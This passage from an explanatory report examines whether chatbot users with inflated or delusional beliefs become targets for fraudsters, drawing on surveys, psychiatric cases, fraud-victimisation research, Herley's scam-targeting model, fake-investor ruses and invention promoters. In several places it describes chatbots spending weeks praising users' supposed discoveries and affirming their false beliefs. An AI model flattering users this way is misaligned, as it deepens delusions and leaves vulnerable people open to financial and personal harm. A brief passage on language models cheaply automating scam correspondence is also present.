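These totals also don't show how many of the 17 people had grandiose beliefs. Someone who thought a chatbot was conscious, for example, might have lost money by neglecting a business without believing they had made a discovery. Even if all 17 had held grandiose beliefs, an exploiter's involvement would still be a guess.

The true number of losses could be higher. The survey did not ask about outcomes systematically, and Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome nobody mentioned may still have happened. Thirty people still had symptoms at the time of the report, and some may have lost money later. However, nobody verified the accounts, which came from people who chose to respond because they wanted to report harm. Losses are therefore probably more common in this group than among chatbot users in general.

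The survey provides firmer evidence of isolation, which could make exploitation easier by leaving users with fewer people to ask about a stranger's offer. Raters found isolation in 105 accounts. It appeared in 84% of the accounts written by other people but only 31% of those written by users. Users may not have noticed their own withdrawal, or relatives may have written mainly about the worst cases. Sixty-one accounts described the breakdown of a relationship, and at least 29 of those also reported isolation.

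### Exploitation without a chatbot

Psychiatrists have recorded clearer cases of outsiders exploiting people's false beliefs, but no chatbot is known to have been involved. *Exploitation of Individuals With Psychosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes two patients with schizophrenia under pseudonyms.

Monica, aged 30, had delusional guilt about a boyfriend who had died several years earlier. She heard spirits and consulted an online medium to communicate with them. The medium, who had been in contact with her for years, pressed her to keep up the relationship and asked for money. The article does not state whether she paid. When her family urged her to break off contact, she came to see them as dismissive and controlling. Her psychosis worsened amid the broken contact, the family conflict and pressure from the medium. In hospital, she became angry when clinicians raised the possibility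 of fraud.

Monica's belief was about guilt, so it was not grandiose. The medium may also have sincerely believed in the spirits, in which case the requests for money were harmful but did not come from an exploiter. The case is still relevant because Monica trusted the medium, who confirmed her belief, more than the family and doctors who tried to help by challenging it. A chatbot user who meets an enthusiastic investor could plausibly trust the investor over a sceptical relative.

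Collin, aged 43, wanted financial independence and spent hours on cryptocurrency and get-rich-quick schemes he found through apps and messaging services. The schemes promised to pay him for "work" but never did. He left therapy sessions to check his accounts and missed chances at real jobs. Over time, the schemes became part of his delusions. Sometimes he believed that someone was deliberately blocking his payments, and sometimes that he was now wealthy.

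Collin lost labour and opportunities, which a tally of stolen money would not include. His case also reverses part of the expected sequence, because the schemes' false promise of wealth later became part of his delusions. An exploiter who can supply a grandiose belief about money does not need to find someone who already has one.

The deception also came first in a case from Hungary. *Psychiatrists detail a harrowing case of internet-induced erotomania* (Dolan, 2024) summarises the case from the journal BMC Psychiatry. Erotomania is a delusion that another person, usually of higher status, is in love with the patient. A 70-year-old retired cook praised a musician's work on social media, and a fraudster posing as the musician began writing to her. Over more than a year, the impostor persuaded her that he loved her. She changed her appearance or habits for him and made financial sacrifices.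 She attempted suicide after his demands became overwhelming and her husband intervened.

Her psychiatrists diagnosed an erotomanic delusion induced by the fraud. The diagnosis is debatable on Dolan's account, because someone really had been telling her he loved her. A person can reach a false belief from false evidence without being deluded, and she gradually accepted in treatment that the relationship was fraudulent. But she was isolated and depressed and had mild cognitive impairment, all of which may have made the belief harder to give up.

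The same difficulty arises with chatbot users who have read hundreds of messages praising a discovery. Their risk of exploitation depends less on the diagnosis than on whether a competent outsider could persuade them to give up the belief, and whether an exploiter is there to contradict that outsider.

### Why direct cases could be missing from the record

Victims of this kind of exploitation have strong reasons to stay silent, because speaking up means admitting that a chatbot misled them and then a person did too. Alary, speaking about the episode in general, told Slate that "you sound crazy, so you keep it to yourself".

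The people who collect these stories also have interests other than documenting human predators. Lawyers suing OpenAI need to show what ChatGPT did, and a human fraudster would give the company someone else to blame. Journalists writing about chatbots may treat an investor as a minor part of the story, as Landymore did. A victim who reports a fake investor to the police may never mention the months of conversation with a chatbot that made the offer believable.

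The available accounts also overlap. Brooks is a plaintiff, has appeared in news reports and moderates the Human Line support group, whose moderators invited researchers and reporters to contact members willing to talk. He may also have completed the survey. Adding up the lawsuits, news stories and survey responses would count some people more than once, and searching through the same network would keep finding the same kinds of harm.

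Another possibility is that exploitation is uncommon. Several of these users wrote to governments and politicians, bought equipment or kept their plans secret, none of which would lead them directly to a fraudster. Their episodes were also often short, which leaves less time for a stranger to gain someone's trust. Among the 84 survey accounts that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months.

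Even a low rate could affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people if the chatbot had 800 million weekly users. Morrin and colleagues cite a later figure of 900 million. NPR could not verify OpenAI's estimate, which includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT and leaves out people with inflated beliefs who show no sign of illness. None of these numbers measures how often users are exploited.

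Future surveys could ask who received money, labour or property, how that person first made contact, and what they knew about the user's belief. The Psychiatric Times article already recommends that clinicians ask patients about requests for money. The answers would be direct evidence of exploitation if they showed, with support from messages or payment records, that someone such as a fake investor or spiritual influencer had recognised a chatbot-encouraged belief and used it to get what they wanted.

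## Who becomes a fraud victim, and how far these users fit the pattern

Direct cases of compound harm are scarce, so much of the evidence on the risk has to come from research on ordinary fraud. If chatbot users with inflated beliefs resemble known fraud victims in relevant ways, they probably face a higher risk too. The researchers did not ask anyone about chatbots, so every comparison with these users is an inference.

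### What a crime requires

According to routine activity theory, a crime requires a motivated offender to meet a suitable target when no capable guardian is present. A capable guardian is anyone or anything whose presence makes a crime less likely, such as a relative, a bank's check or a sceptical adviser. The theory puts more weight on people's habits than on their age or sex. Someone who answers every call from an unknown number will speak to more fraudsters than an equally trusting neighbour who ignores such calls.

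*Social Inequality and Predatory Criminal Victimization* (Cohen, Kluegel and Land, 1981) sets out a related opportunity model with five factors. Exposure is how visible and accessible a person is to offenders, and proximity is how near the offenders are. Attractiveness is what an offender stands to gain from the target, and guardianship is how well the target is protected. The fifth factor is the nature of the crime, which limits what an offender can do. Unlike a burglar, who can steal while no one is home, the stranger who wants $4,000 from the woman with the battery has to get her to send it.

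Her announcement on social media exposes her to offenders. Joining an online group where inventors look for money brings her into proximity with them, even if they live far away. She is an attractive target if she has savings and seems ready to spend them. Her brother could be a guardian, but only if she tells him about the offer and he can recognise a fraud.

Cohen and colleagues tested their model on assault, burglary and personal larceny. Other things being equal, the poor, the old and the non-white were not the most likely victims, although people usually thought they were the most vulnerable. Applying the model to fraud requires an extra step, because fraud victims usually have to cooperate.

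### Approach, response and loss

A fraudster has to reach someone, get a response and then obtain the money. Studies that count only victims can't distinguish the risks at each step. *Personal Fraud*, by Titus and Gover, describes a 1995 survey of 1,246 American adults that partly separates them. In the previous year, 31% had encountered at least one attempted fraud, and the fraudsters succeeded with 48% of these people, or 15% of the whole sample. At the same success rate, if twice as many people had encountered an attempt, about 30% of the sample would have become victims. Victims' losses ranged from nothing to $65,000, so responding did not always lead to a loss.

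Much of older people's apparent vulnerability to investment fraud may come from the number of dubious offers they receive. In *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*, Kieffer and Mottola (2016) analysed survey answers from 1,573 Americans aged 40 and over. Each extra ten years of age raised the odds of having been an investment-fraud victim by 31%. When they accounted for people's financial knowledge and attitudes, and for how many kinds of dubious investment offer each person had received, the increase fell to 16% and was no longer statistically significant.

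Each additional kind of dubious offer people received raised their odds of victimisation by about 84%. Part of this link is unavoidable, because nobody can fall for an offer they never received. Victims may also remember these offers better than other people do.

An inflated belief could affect the three risks differently. If the woman keeps her battery secret, few fraudsters will approach her, but she may be very likely to respond to one who does. If she tells everyone about it but checks each offer with a lawyer, many will approach her, and she may lose nothing.

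Self-control seems to matter most once a fraudster has made contact. *Low Self-Control, Routine Activities, and Fraud Victimization* (Holtfreter, Reisig and Pratt, 2008) used a survey of 922 adults in Florida. Each additional way people bought things remotely, such as by phone or from an infomercial, raised their odds of becoming a target by 61%. Low self-control, which the researchers measured as a preference for risk and immediate gratification, had no effect on who became a target, but each additional marker of it raised the odds of falling for the fraud by 302%. The odds roughly quadruple, but the probability rises by less, so someone with a 10% chance of falling for a fraud would go to about 31%.

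Later research found that low self-control can also make people more likely to be targeted by fraudsters. Reisig and Holtfreter (2013), in *Shopping fraud victimization among the elderly*, surveyed 2,000 people aged 60 and over in Arizona and Florida, and found that those with less self-control were more likely to be targeted and to become victims. *Low Self-Control, Information Disclosure, and the Risk of Online Fraud*, which draws on a 2014 survey of 1,539 Americans, suggests one possible reason. People with low self-control disclosed more personal information online and were more often targeted by fraudulent emails. A user who posts a phone number and a valuation at three in the morning would fit this pattern, whether their low self-control was a lasting trait or the result of a few weeks of mania.

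Titus and Gover also report that attempts were less likely to succeed when the target had heard of that type of fraud or tried to investigate before responding. The woman may know about lottery scams and still not recognise an offer to fund a battery as a similar scam.

### How investment-fraud victims differ from other investors

Victims of investment fraud may be the closest comparison for someone courted by a fake investor. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and Pak, 2020) compared 214 victims with 813 general investors by telephone. The victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded more often and bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars. They were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew.

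AARP, an American organisation for older people, sponsored the survey and published figures for some of these differences. The cold-call figure comes from Fox Business' *Are You Vulnerable to Investment Fraud?*, and the others come from AARP.

| Behaviour or belief | Victims (%) | General investors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made five or more investment decisions in a year | 42 | 11 |
| Had invested because of a cold call | 24 | 6 |
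| Received at least one investment sales call a month | 58 | 32 |
| Agreed that acquiring money is among life's most important achievements | 60 | 41 |
| Agreed that unregulated investments often bring the most profitable returns | 48 | 30 |

The two groups differed more in their habits than in their beliefs. Victims were about four times as likely to make frequent investment decisions, but only about one and a half times as likely to see money as a major achievement. The cold-call figure is partly circular, because the investment some victims bought over the phone was presumably the fraud itself.

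The survey cannot show whether the differences between victims and other investors existed before the fraud. Doug Shadel, one of the researchers, told AARP that the victims' views on wealth might have developed afterwards. Some victims remained interested in new offers because they needed to make up their losses. The researchers also recruited the two groups differently, taking the victims from a database of known fraud victims and finding the other investors by dialling random landlines, according to AARP's *Survey Identifies Common Traits in Victims of Investment Fraud* (2017).

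Most of these habits have no obvious counterpart among chatbot users. For example, an inventor who has never bought shares does not trade often and is not on brokers' call lists. The link to materialism is also uncertain, since people with grandiose beliefs may care more about purpose or recognition than about money. An exploiter might have more success offering them a place in history than promising a 50% return.

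Confidence looks like a better match, but the research concerns confidence about money. Kieffer and Mottola found that people who knew more about finance were more likely to have been victims of investment fraud. Each additional correct answer was associated with 40% higher odds, or 19% after accounting for the number of offers people received. They suggest that knowledge may make people overconfident and therefore feel invulnerable. They cite a study that linked overconfidence to fraud, but that study did not test whether overconfidence explains the effect of financial knowledge.

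Overconfident people may also take some precautions. *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2024) found that overconfident investors and financially literate ones each shared several characteristics with fraud victims. Of the two groups, only the overconfident investors favoured background checks on investment professionals. The study compared traits, so resembling victims does not mean that these investors had lost money.

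The woman may be far too confident about electrodes but know that she understands nothing about venture capital. She would then be at risk because she would defer to the stranger on every financial question, including the $4,000 in legal costs. If a chatbot told her that she had a rare mind, rather than that her battery was good, she might become overconfident about finance too. Nobody has tested whether confidence spreads from one subject to another like this.

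Victims' profiles also vary with the type of fraud. An earlier AARP survey, which included 723 victims, found that investment-fraud victims were more likely than the general population to be married men with some college education and an income of at least $50,000. Lottery-fraud victims were more likely to be single and to have less education and money. The woman's supposed investor is offering something closer to a fake lottery prize, so it is unclear which group she should resemble.

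### Why having company may not be enough

The opportunity model implies that people with family around them should be safer. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this among people who had already responded to a fraud. The study had funding from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, and obtained addresses from postal inspectors who had intercepted payments to mail fraudsters. It analysed 823 survey replies from people aged 60 and over, whose average age was 77.7. Respondents reported paying an average of 7.6 times in the past year in response to five types of fraud, including fake prizes, investments and romances.

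People reported 46% more frauds for each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale. Those who doubted they could find $2,000 for an emergency reported 30% more than those who thought they could. People who bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards reported about 50% more than those who bought neither. Each additional point on a four-point scale of risky routines, such as entering sweepstakes and staying on the line with telemarketers, was associated with 44% more frauds.

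Living with others made no detectable difference to the number of fraud incidents, and neither did frequent contact with friends and family. The estimated effect of living with others was close to zero, but the range of uncertainty ran from an 18% reduction in incidents to a 26% increase, so a modest benefit is still possible. People who often asked others for financial advice did not report less fraud either, and in a second analysis that left out incomplete replies, they reported significantly more.

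DeLiema, Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. Victims may not discuss an offer with relatives, perhaps because the fraudster has told them to keep it secret, or they may hear about it from someone they trust. The second is plausible for investment fraud. Kieffer and Mottola cite a survey in which 34% of people who had joined a fraudulent investment met the seller through a friend. Fraud could also lead people to ask for advice, since someone who has lost money several times has good reason to seek help.

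Everyone in the sample lived in a household that had already sent money to a fraudster. The study therefore compares people who reported few frauds with people who reported many, and cannot show whether having company stops someone from becoming a victim. For example, if a husband talked his wife out of her first payment, their household would not be on the inspectors' list.

If the finding applies to chatbot users, living with a partner does not necessarily protect them from fraud. James's friends knew too little about his project to warn him about any fraudulent offer.

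### Victimisation among people with mental illness

Some users with inflated beliefs are psychotic or manic, and research on mental illness may be a better guide to their risk than surveys of investors, though much of it concerns crimes other than fraud. *Risk of being subjected to crime, including violent crime* (Dean, Laursen and colleagues, 2018), a study of more than two million people, used Danish police data to examine crime against people after the onset of a mental illness. According to the Lincoln Daily News, the risk of being a victim of any police-reported crime was 50% higher for men with a mental illness and 64% higher for women. For violent crime, it was 76% higher for men and almost three times as high for women.

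Those figures cover all mental illnesses, and the strongest links were with substance abuse and personality disorders. They also don't measure fraud separately. Police data would probably miss many frauds anyway, because victims often tell no one.

Patients with psychosis become victims of crime at four to six times the rate of the general population, and about one in five is victimised each year, according to Psychiatric News' *Risk of Victimization Is High in Patients With Psychosis, Meta-Analysis Finds* (2018). These figures cover crime in general, so they don't show that the risk of fraud is four to six times higher. The researchers suggest that delusions and manic symptoms may make someone a more attractive target.

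How much more often people with severe mental illness are victimized than other people depends heavily on the crime. *Criminal Victimisation in People with Severe Mental Illness*, a survey of 956 Dutch outpatients, found that they were about twice as likely as other people to receive violent threats and nearly five times as likely to be physically assaulted. These ratios don't measure the risk of being defrauded by a fake investor.

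*Please tell me what happened* (de Vries, Pijnenborg and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 353 patients with psychotic disorders in the northern Netherlands. In the previous year, 32.6% had been victims of a crime, compared with 21.3% of the region's general population. The study counted fraud and internet scams among "other" crimes, which 4.1% of patients had experienced, compared with 0.8% of the population.

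That fivefold difference is based on only 14 patients, and the category also includes stalking and psychological abuse, so it is unclear how many of them had encountered a fraudster. The comparison also did not adjust for differences in age, sex or income. When patients described the most recent such crime against them, strangers were responsible in 11 of 25 cases. Most of the others involved friends, acquaintances, fellow patients or partners. If exploitation of grandiose users follows the same pattern, warnings only about strangers would leave out more than half of the cases.

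*Caught in the Web* (Holkar and Lees, 2020), a report from the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British research charity, includes a nationally representative poll of 2,000 people. Of those who had ever had a mental health problem, 23% had lost money or given away personal details in an online scam, compared with 8% of everyone else. In a separate survey of people with mental health problems, 74% of the 78 scam victims said the scam had happened during a period of poor mental health.

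The poll covers any mental health problem, and depression, for example, may affect judgement very differently from grandiosity. Respondents in the separate survey described low energy and poor concentration as well as impulsiveness. The threefold difference also does not show that illness made people vulnerable. Both questions covered a person's whole life, so the scam may have come before the illness, and 28% of scam victims had felt depressed as a result of being scammed.

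Together, these studies make it likely that people who are mentally unwell face a higher risk of online fraud, but they do not show that grandiose beliefs are the likely reason. Psychiatric Times likewise describes the evidence on technology-related victimisation in psychosis as limited. These figures may not apply to users whose inflated beliefs do not amount to an illness.

### How chatbot users compare

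In the table below, the fit is "good" if fraud research links a factor to victimisation and the same factor appears often in reports of chatbot users. It is "unknown" if evidence is missing for either group, and "poor" if fraud victims and chatbot users clearly differ. These ratings are judgements, because no study has measured both groups in the same way.

| Factor | Evidence from fraud research | Evidence about chatbot users | Fit |
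|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Overconfident investors share traits with victims | Users are confident about a discovery, but perhaps not about money | Unknown |
| Isolation | Lonelier victims reported more frauds | Isolation appeared in 105 of 185 survey accounts | Good |
| Impulsiveness | Low self-control raised the odds of falling for a fraud | Some users became manic; no study measured self-control | Unknown, but plausible in mania |
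| Sleep loss | None of these studies measured it | Alary wrote code in days-long binges | Unknown |
| Job loss | People short of emergency money reported more frauds | Thomas lost his job; no overall rate exists | Unknown |
| Secrecy | Fraudsters may tell victims to keep offers secret | Some users hid their projects, others announced them | Good after contact, poor before it |
| Liquid savings | Higher earners received more investment offers, but people short of money reported more frauds | Some users spent thousands; nobody has surveyed their savings | Unknown |
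| Age | The mail-fraud victims averaged 77.7 years | Reported users are mostly much younger | Poor |

Isolation has the best support, though the match is imperfect. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues measured how lonely people felt, while the clinicians who read the 185 accounts looked for isolation. A user who has stopped seeing friends but talks to an affectionate chatbot all day may be isolated without feeling lonely. We can only guess whether that person would be more or less receptive to a friendly stranger.

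Losing a job could make a person more vulnerable to fraud by leaving them short of money, which makes an offer of a large payment more tempting, and by removing colleagues who might have questioned the offer. AARP advises people not to make investment decisions soon after losing a job or suffering another stressful event. But someone who resigns to work on a battery she believes will change the world may feel liberated rather than stressed, and ignore advice meant for people in distress.

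Secrecy protects a user only until a fraudster finds them, perhaps through an enquiry about patents. After that, it keeps people who might object from hearing about the fraudster, so whether this contact has happened yet matters more than how secretive the user is.

Savings have a clearer effect on how much someone can lose than on whether they lose anything. Kieffer and Mottola found that people with household incomes of $50,000 or more received 26% more kinds of fraudulent investment offer. They also note that investors can be vulnerable at "wealth events", such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. A user with no savings could still borrow money, or could give up labour or a share of the invention, which fraud surveys rarely count.

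These users fit the mail-fraud study poorly on age partly because the researchers removed everyone under 60. But only 83 respondents were that young, so the original group was old too. Younger users may also be at risk. In the 1995 survey that Titus and Gover describe, people aged 65 and over were less likely than others to report being victims of fraud, and the Government of Canada's *Who is vulnerable to fraud* lists people under 30 among the most likely victims. Still, findings about pensioners who answer junk mail may not hold for a man in his twenties who writes to politicians about the stock market.

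These risks shouldn't be multiplied into a single score, because the figures measure different things. The 302% from Florida is a change in the odds that a targeted person falls for a fraud, while the 46% for loneliness is a change in the number of frauds among people already known to have paid. Several factors also tend to occur together, so counting each one separately would exaggerate the danger. A manic user, for example, may stop sleeping, lose a job and quarrel with relatives within the same month.

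### Whether profiling blames the victim

Readers who learn that materialistic, impulsive and overconfident people lose money to fraud may conclude that the victims deserved it. Titus and Gover discuss an extreme version of this view from a 1983 paper. In it, Delord-Raynal portrays fraud victims as greedy people who see the con artist as an accomplice. On that account, some victims stay silent because a complaint would reveal their own dishonest intentions.

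Titus and Gover reply that this could apply at most to certain victims of certain frauds. They still think researchers must study what victims do, because many frauds cannot succeed without the victim's cooperation. The amount of cooperation ranges from none, as when a woman's card details are stolen, to a good deal, as when a man answers an advertisement, loses his money and then pays a second fraudster to recover it. Describing his part explains how the crime happened, but the people who deceived him remain responsible for the deception.

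Fraudsters also exploit traits that most people admire. Titus and Gover mention generosity in charity frauds, respect for authority in frauds by fake inspectors, and an unsuspicious nature in advance-fee fraud. The woman with the battery may want to give the world cheap energy, and that wish is not a character flaw even if a stranger uses it to get her to pay $4,000. If a chatbot spent weeks encouraging her belief that the battery works, her certainty is partly a result of that encouragement.

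This reply answers the moral objection better than the practical one. Even a neutral list of risk factors can do harm if a bank uses it to refuse a refund or relatives use it to shame a victim. Kieffer and Mottola cite a survey in which nearly half of fraud victims blamed themselves, and embarrassment is one reason victims do not report fraud.

A profile also describes groups far better than individuals. Shadel warned that even someone with every trait in the investor survey would not necessarily lose money. In Holkar and Lees' poll, 77% of people who had experienced a mental health problem had never been the victim of an online scam. A relative who tells the woman she is the type to be cheated will probably offend her and may well be wrong. The relative can instead ask who wants the $4,000 and why, which requires no judgement of her character.

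## How exploiters find such users and take their money

The stranger who wants $4,000 from the woman with the battery must first find someone like her. Most people would ignore his offer, and some would waste his time by exchanging messages for weeks before seeing through it.

### Why fraudsters want sceptics to stay away

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains how fraudsters might limit this waste. Its example is the advance-fee fraud email that offers a stranger a share of a hidden fortune. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% gave a different West African country, even though many people already associated Nigeria with this fraud. Since the scammers made up the stolen fortune and the secret safety deposit box, they could just as easily have named a different country.

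Herley argues that a more believable scam email would bring more replies but less profit. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, which wastes the scammer's time if the person asks questions for three weeks and then backs out. An absurd story puts most such people off at the start. It also puts off anyone who shows the email to a sensible relative, so the people who do reply tend to be credulous and have nobody advising them.

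Suppose that a share d of the population would pay if the fraudster pursued them. He pursues a share t of these payers and a share f of everyone else. Each payer brings him a net gain G, and each non-payer costs him C in wasted effort. Pursuit is profitable when

d·t·G > (1 − d)·f·C

The left side is his gain from people who pay and the right side is his loss on those who don't, both averaged over the whole population. Suppose C is $50 and G is $2,000. If he can't tell the two groups apart, he pursues them at the same rate (f = t) and makes money only if more than about 2.4% of people would pay. If he is a tenth as likely to pursue a non-payer as a payer (f/t = 0.1), the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

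If 100 out of 10,000 people would pay, and the fraudster corresponds with all 10,000, he gains $200,000 from the payers but spends $495,000 on the rest, so he loses $295,000. If he instead writes an email so strange that only 80 payers and 792 non-payers answer, he loses 20 payers but still gains $160,000, spends $39,600 on the non-payers and keeps $120,400.

Herley derived this explanation from a model, not from observing fraudsters at work. Fraudsters may simply have copied emails that had made money before, without knowing why they worked. In the model, fraudsters learn to recognise payers by meeting them, so they learn little when payers are rare. In some of Herley's calculations, a population with a tenth as many payers yields only a thousandth as many victims.

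### How a public claim could do the sorting

In Herley's model, an absurd scam email gets credulous people to identify themselves by replying. Someone who announces a priceless discovery on social media may do so before any scammer has written to them. This extension of the model is an inference, and nobody has tested it on chatbot users.

Herley assumes that a fraudster can give each person a rough score from visible details, such as where they live or work. A stranger could learn much more from the woman's announcement. It shows that she believes in a very large payoff and suggests that nobody close to her has talked her out of it. If she adds that she is looking for funding, the stranger also learns which offer she would welcome. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of ordinary social media users would pay a fake investor's fee, but 5% of people who post such claims would. A fraudster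 with the costs above would lose money by pursuing users at random but make money by pursuing everyone who had posted such a claim.

The announcement does not reliably identify a good target. Herley notes that wealth alone does not make someone a good target, because the fraudster still has to extract the money. A believer who has already spent everything on equipment may be willing to pay but have no money left. Conversation with an inventor may also cost the fraudster much more than $50, since she may want to discuss electrodes every night for a month before she pays anything. Engineers can read a public post too, so a sceptic may reach her before the fraudster does.

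Cheap automated conversation could make this sorting less important. If a language model handled most of the correspondence and cut the cost of each failed attempt from $50 to $5, the fraudster could pursue everyone as long as 0.25% of them would pay, the same threshold he reached earlier by sorting people ten times better. He would have less reason to tell absurd stories, and people with ordinary caution would become worth his time. Public believers would still be good targets but would stand out less.

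### Investors who ask for money first

In June 2024, a man calling himself Jacob Laurent emailed a North American AI start-up on behalf of a supposed Luxembourg firm that invested for very rich families. *How Criminals Used an Investment Ruse Coupled with Fake Billionaire Identities* (Veidlinger, 2025) describes what followed. Veidlinger had invested in the start-up and was on the call during which the money disappeared.

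Laurent introduced the start-up's chief executive to a man who claimed to belong to the Getty oil family. He offered to invest $5 million at a valuation well above that of the previous funding round and invited the chief executive to his yacht. Then he withdrew, citing a personal emergency. Laurent introduced a second investor, supposedly the nephew of a billionaire art dealer, who said he had to invest before 8 August for tax reasons. They agreed on $8 million. The start-up's lawyers drew up a contract, and the investor approved it.

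The supposed investor asked for money only after this. He said that Swiss rules required a reserve of $1.2 million in cryptocurrency. It would come out of his own investment, but he wanted the start-up to deposit at least $400,000 first as proof of funds. The chief executive refused to use the company's cash and offered $50,000 of his own. He hesitated again when the investor asked to inspect the deposit, but agreed because only his personal savings were at stake. The thieves took almost all of the deposit on 23 August. When the chief executive confronted them, the supposed investor pressed him to keep quiet to avoid public humiliation.

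The case is only an analogy here, because Veidlinger does not report that a chatbot had inflated anyone's view of the company. It shows that a fake investor can deceive a working business with lawyers and experienced backers. For *The crypto con scamming founders out of hundreds of thousands of dollars*, Bailey (2024) interviewed seven other founders who had met similar people.

| Target | Promised investment | Reason given for paying first | Outcome |
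|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-up's chief executive | $8 million | Proof of funds | Lost almost $50,000 |
| Property-technology founder | £2 million | Commission | Lost £200,000 |
| Crypto start-up founder | About $2 million | Payment back to the investors in cryptocurrency | Lost $220,000 |
| Cindy Gallop, founder of an adult-content business | £10 million | Commission of $500,000 | Refused and lost nothing |

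After that article, ten more start-ups reported similar approaches. Of the 17 known by then, five had lost money (Bailey, 2025, *Crypto scammers still targeting startup founders and VCs*). That proportion is not the fraud's success rate, because founders who deleted the first email had nothing to tell a journalist, and some who lost money were probably too embarrassed to come forward.

These frauds cost far more to run than a chain of emails, because the supposed investors met founders in restaurants in Milan and in hotels or offices elsewhere in Europe, and those meetings could hardly have been free. They can still be profitable under Herley's formula. If a failed attempt costs $3,000 and a successful one brings in $200,000, the fraudster profits once about 1.5% of the founders he pursues pay him.

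The founder who lost $220,000 told Bailey that he knew his technical field well and thought he was the last person who could fall for such a scam. He found the demand for cryptocurrency a little strange but accepted the explanation because he had never raised capital before. The woman with the battery may know just as little about raising money.

A sincere investor, as Joe Alary's may have been, is not an exploiter, even if he is slow, demanding or bad at business. Nor is an investor who charges for genuine legal work after saying plainly that it might not lead to an investment.

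### Firms that praise every invention

More people are trying to patent ideas without professional help. In Australia, a provisional application secures a date for an idea and gives the inventor 12 months to decide whether to file a full one. According to IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026), provisional filings rose from 4,343 in 2024 to 6,867 in 2025. In 2025, 63% of the applicants had never filed for a patent before, and 52% applied without a patent attorney, up from 27% the year before.

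Australia's patent office, IP Australia, considers this pattern consistent with the use of AI tools. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) finds no other plausible explanation. Neither source measured how applicants used AI, and many applicants may have sound ideas and modest hopes. But people who file alone have no attorney to warn them about a dubious promoter. They may also mistake a filing receipt for official approval, although a provisional application is not substantively examined and gives no enforceable protection.

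Invention promoters offer to help such people patent and sell their ideas. World Patent Marketing, a Florida company, did this from 2014 and took in almost $26 million by January 2017. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued the company in March 2017. The *Preliminary Injunction* (2017) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes how the business worked.

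Customers submitted an idea through the company's website. Salespeople told them the company was highly selective and a review team was studying the idea, then called back a few days later to congratulate them. The court found no evidence that a review team existed. One salesperson declared that the company had trained staff to call every invention great. The head of its Chicago office said the company turned down an idea only if it was so outlandish that the caller might be an undercover government agent.

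After congratulating customers, salespeople sold them a report on their idea's prospects for up to $2,000. They attributed the report to researchers at Harvard and MIT, although neither university had a relationship with the company. They then offered a patent package for between $8,995 and $64,995. In early 2017, under a revised business model, salespeople sent about 100 congratulatory emails estimating that customers' patents were worth between $1.05 million and $4 million.

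Steven Harris paid a company nearly $20,000 for help with a pet product. The company's analysis had missed an existing patent on a similar product, so he could not patent his. The company still presented him as a success on its website, and at least three other customers relied on his story when they decided to get in touch. Another inventor spent nearly $40,000 over two and a half years and received a prototype, some samples and a press release.

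These findings were preliminary, and the case ended in a settlement. The FTC announced that the settlement banned the founder, Scott Cooper, and his companies from invention promotion and imposed a judgment of $25,987,192. The FTC agreed to suspend most of it once it received about $1.06 million, or 4% of the total. It also said that many customers had gone into debt or lost their life savings.

World Patent Marketing had to make up a review team to give its customers confidence. A similar company may now find customers whom a chatbot has already made confident. If a chatbot has told the woman that her battery is worth billions, a salesperson who values it at $4 million will sound cautious, and she may trust him more for it. This is conjecture, since none of the World Patent Marketing customers the court described is known to have used a chatbot.

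Some promoters are honest. According to FTC guidance for inventors, they may assess an idea, help build a prototype or find a manufacturer, and they usually earn their money from royalties rather than large upfront fees. Their clients often earn nothing, because very few inventions make money.

### What US promoters must disclose

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 tried to give inventors a way to tell good promoters from bad ones. Seitzinger (2000), in *American Inventors Protection Act of 1999*, lists protection from unscrupulous marketing services among its main provisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35*, a promoter must disclose five things in writing before a customer signs a contract:

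- how many inventions it evaluated in the past five years, and how many evaluations were positive and how many negative
- how many customers contracted with it in the past five years, leaving out those who bought only services such as research or advertising
- how many customers it knows to have made a net profit as a direct result of its services
- how many customers it knows to have obtained licence agreements in the same way
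- the names and addresses of the invention-promotion companies with which it or its officers were affiliated in the past ten years

The share of ideas a promoter approves shows how much its praise is worth. If a company evaluated 2,000 ideas and liked 1,990 of them, its approval is almost no evidence that the woman's battery is good. She can roughly estimate her own chances from the number of customers who made a profit. The list of earlier companies can reveal a promoter who has changed names to escape a bad reputation.

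If a promoter harms a customer by lying or withholding these facts, the customer can sue for the actual loss or choose damages of up to $5,000 instead. If the deception was deliberate, a court can triple the award. The US patent office must also publish complaints about promoters, along with the promoters' replies.

The law has gaps that matter for chatbot users. It covers promoters who advertise in mass media, so as worded it would not require disclosures from a stranger who only sends private messages. It exempts people who take part in the sale of a business's shares or assets, which could cover someone posing as an investor. It also exempts those who evaluate or offer to license an existing patent or a full application already on file. General fraud law still applies to all of them, but they would not have to give the woman the five disclosures.

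Dishonest promoters can also break the rules. The disclosure law had been in force for 14 years when World Patent Marketing opened. In an earlier case, a court barred a group of promoters in 1998 from misrepresenting their services. According to the FTC, they revived the business under another name, and in 2007 a court found them in contempt and ordered them to pay about $59 million.

Even an accurate disclosure may not deter a user with an inflated belief in her idea. If only 3 of a promoter's 1,500 customers made a profit, most people would see a poor investment, but she might conclude that the other 1,497 had worse ideas than hers.

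### Journals, awards and offers to authors

Someone who thinks they have solved a famous problem or written a masterpiece may want recognition more than money. Several kinds of business sell the appearance of recognition. Predatory journals invite people to submit papers and charge a publication fee, but do little or no genuine peer review. Vanity awards congratulate a nominee and then charge for the trophy, the ceremony or the right to display a badge. A supposed agent or publisher may praise an author's book and ask for a marketing fee before pitching it to film studios.

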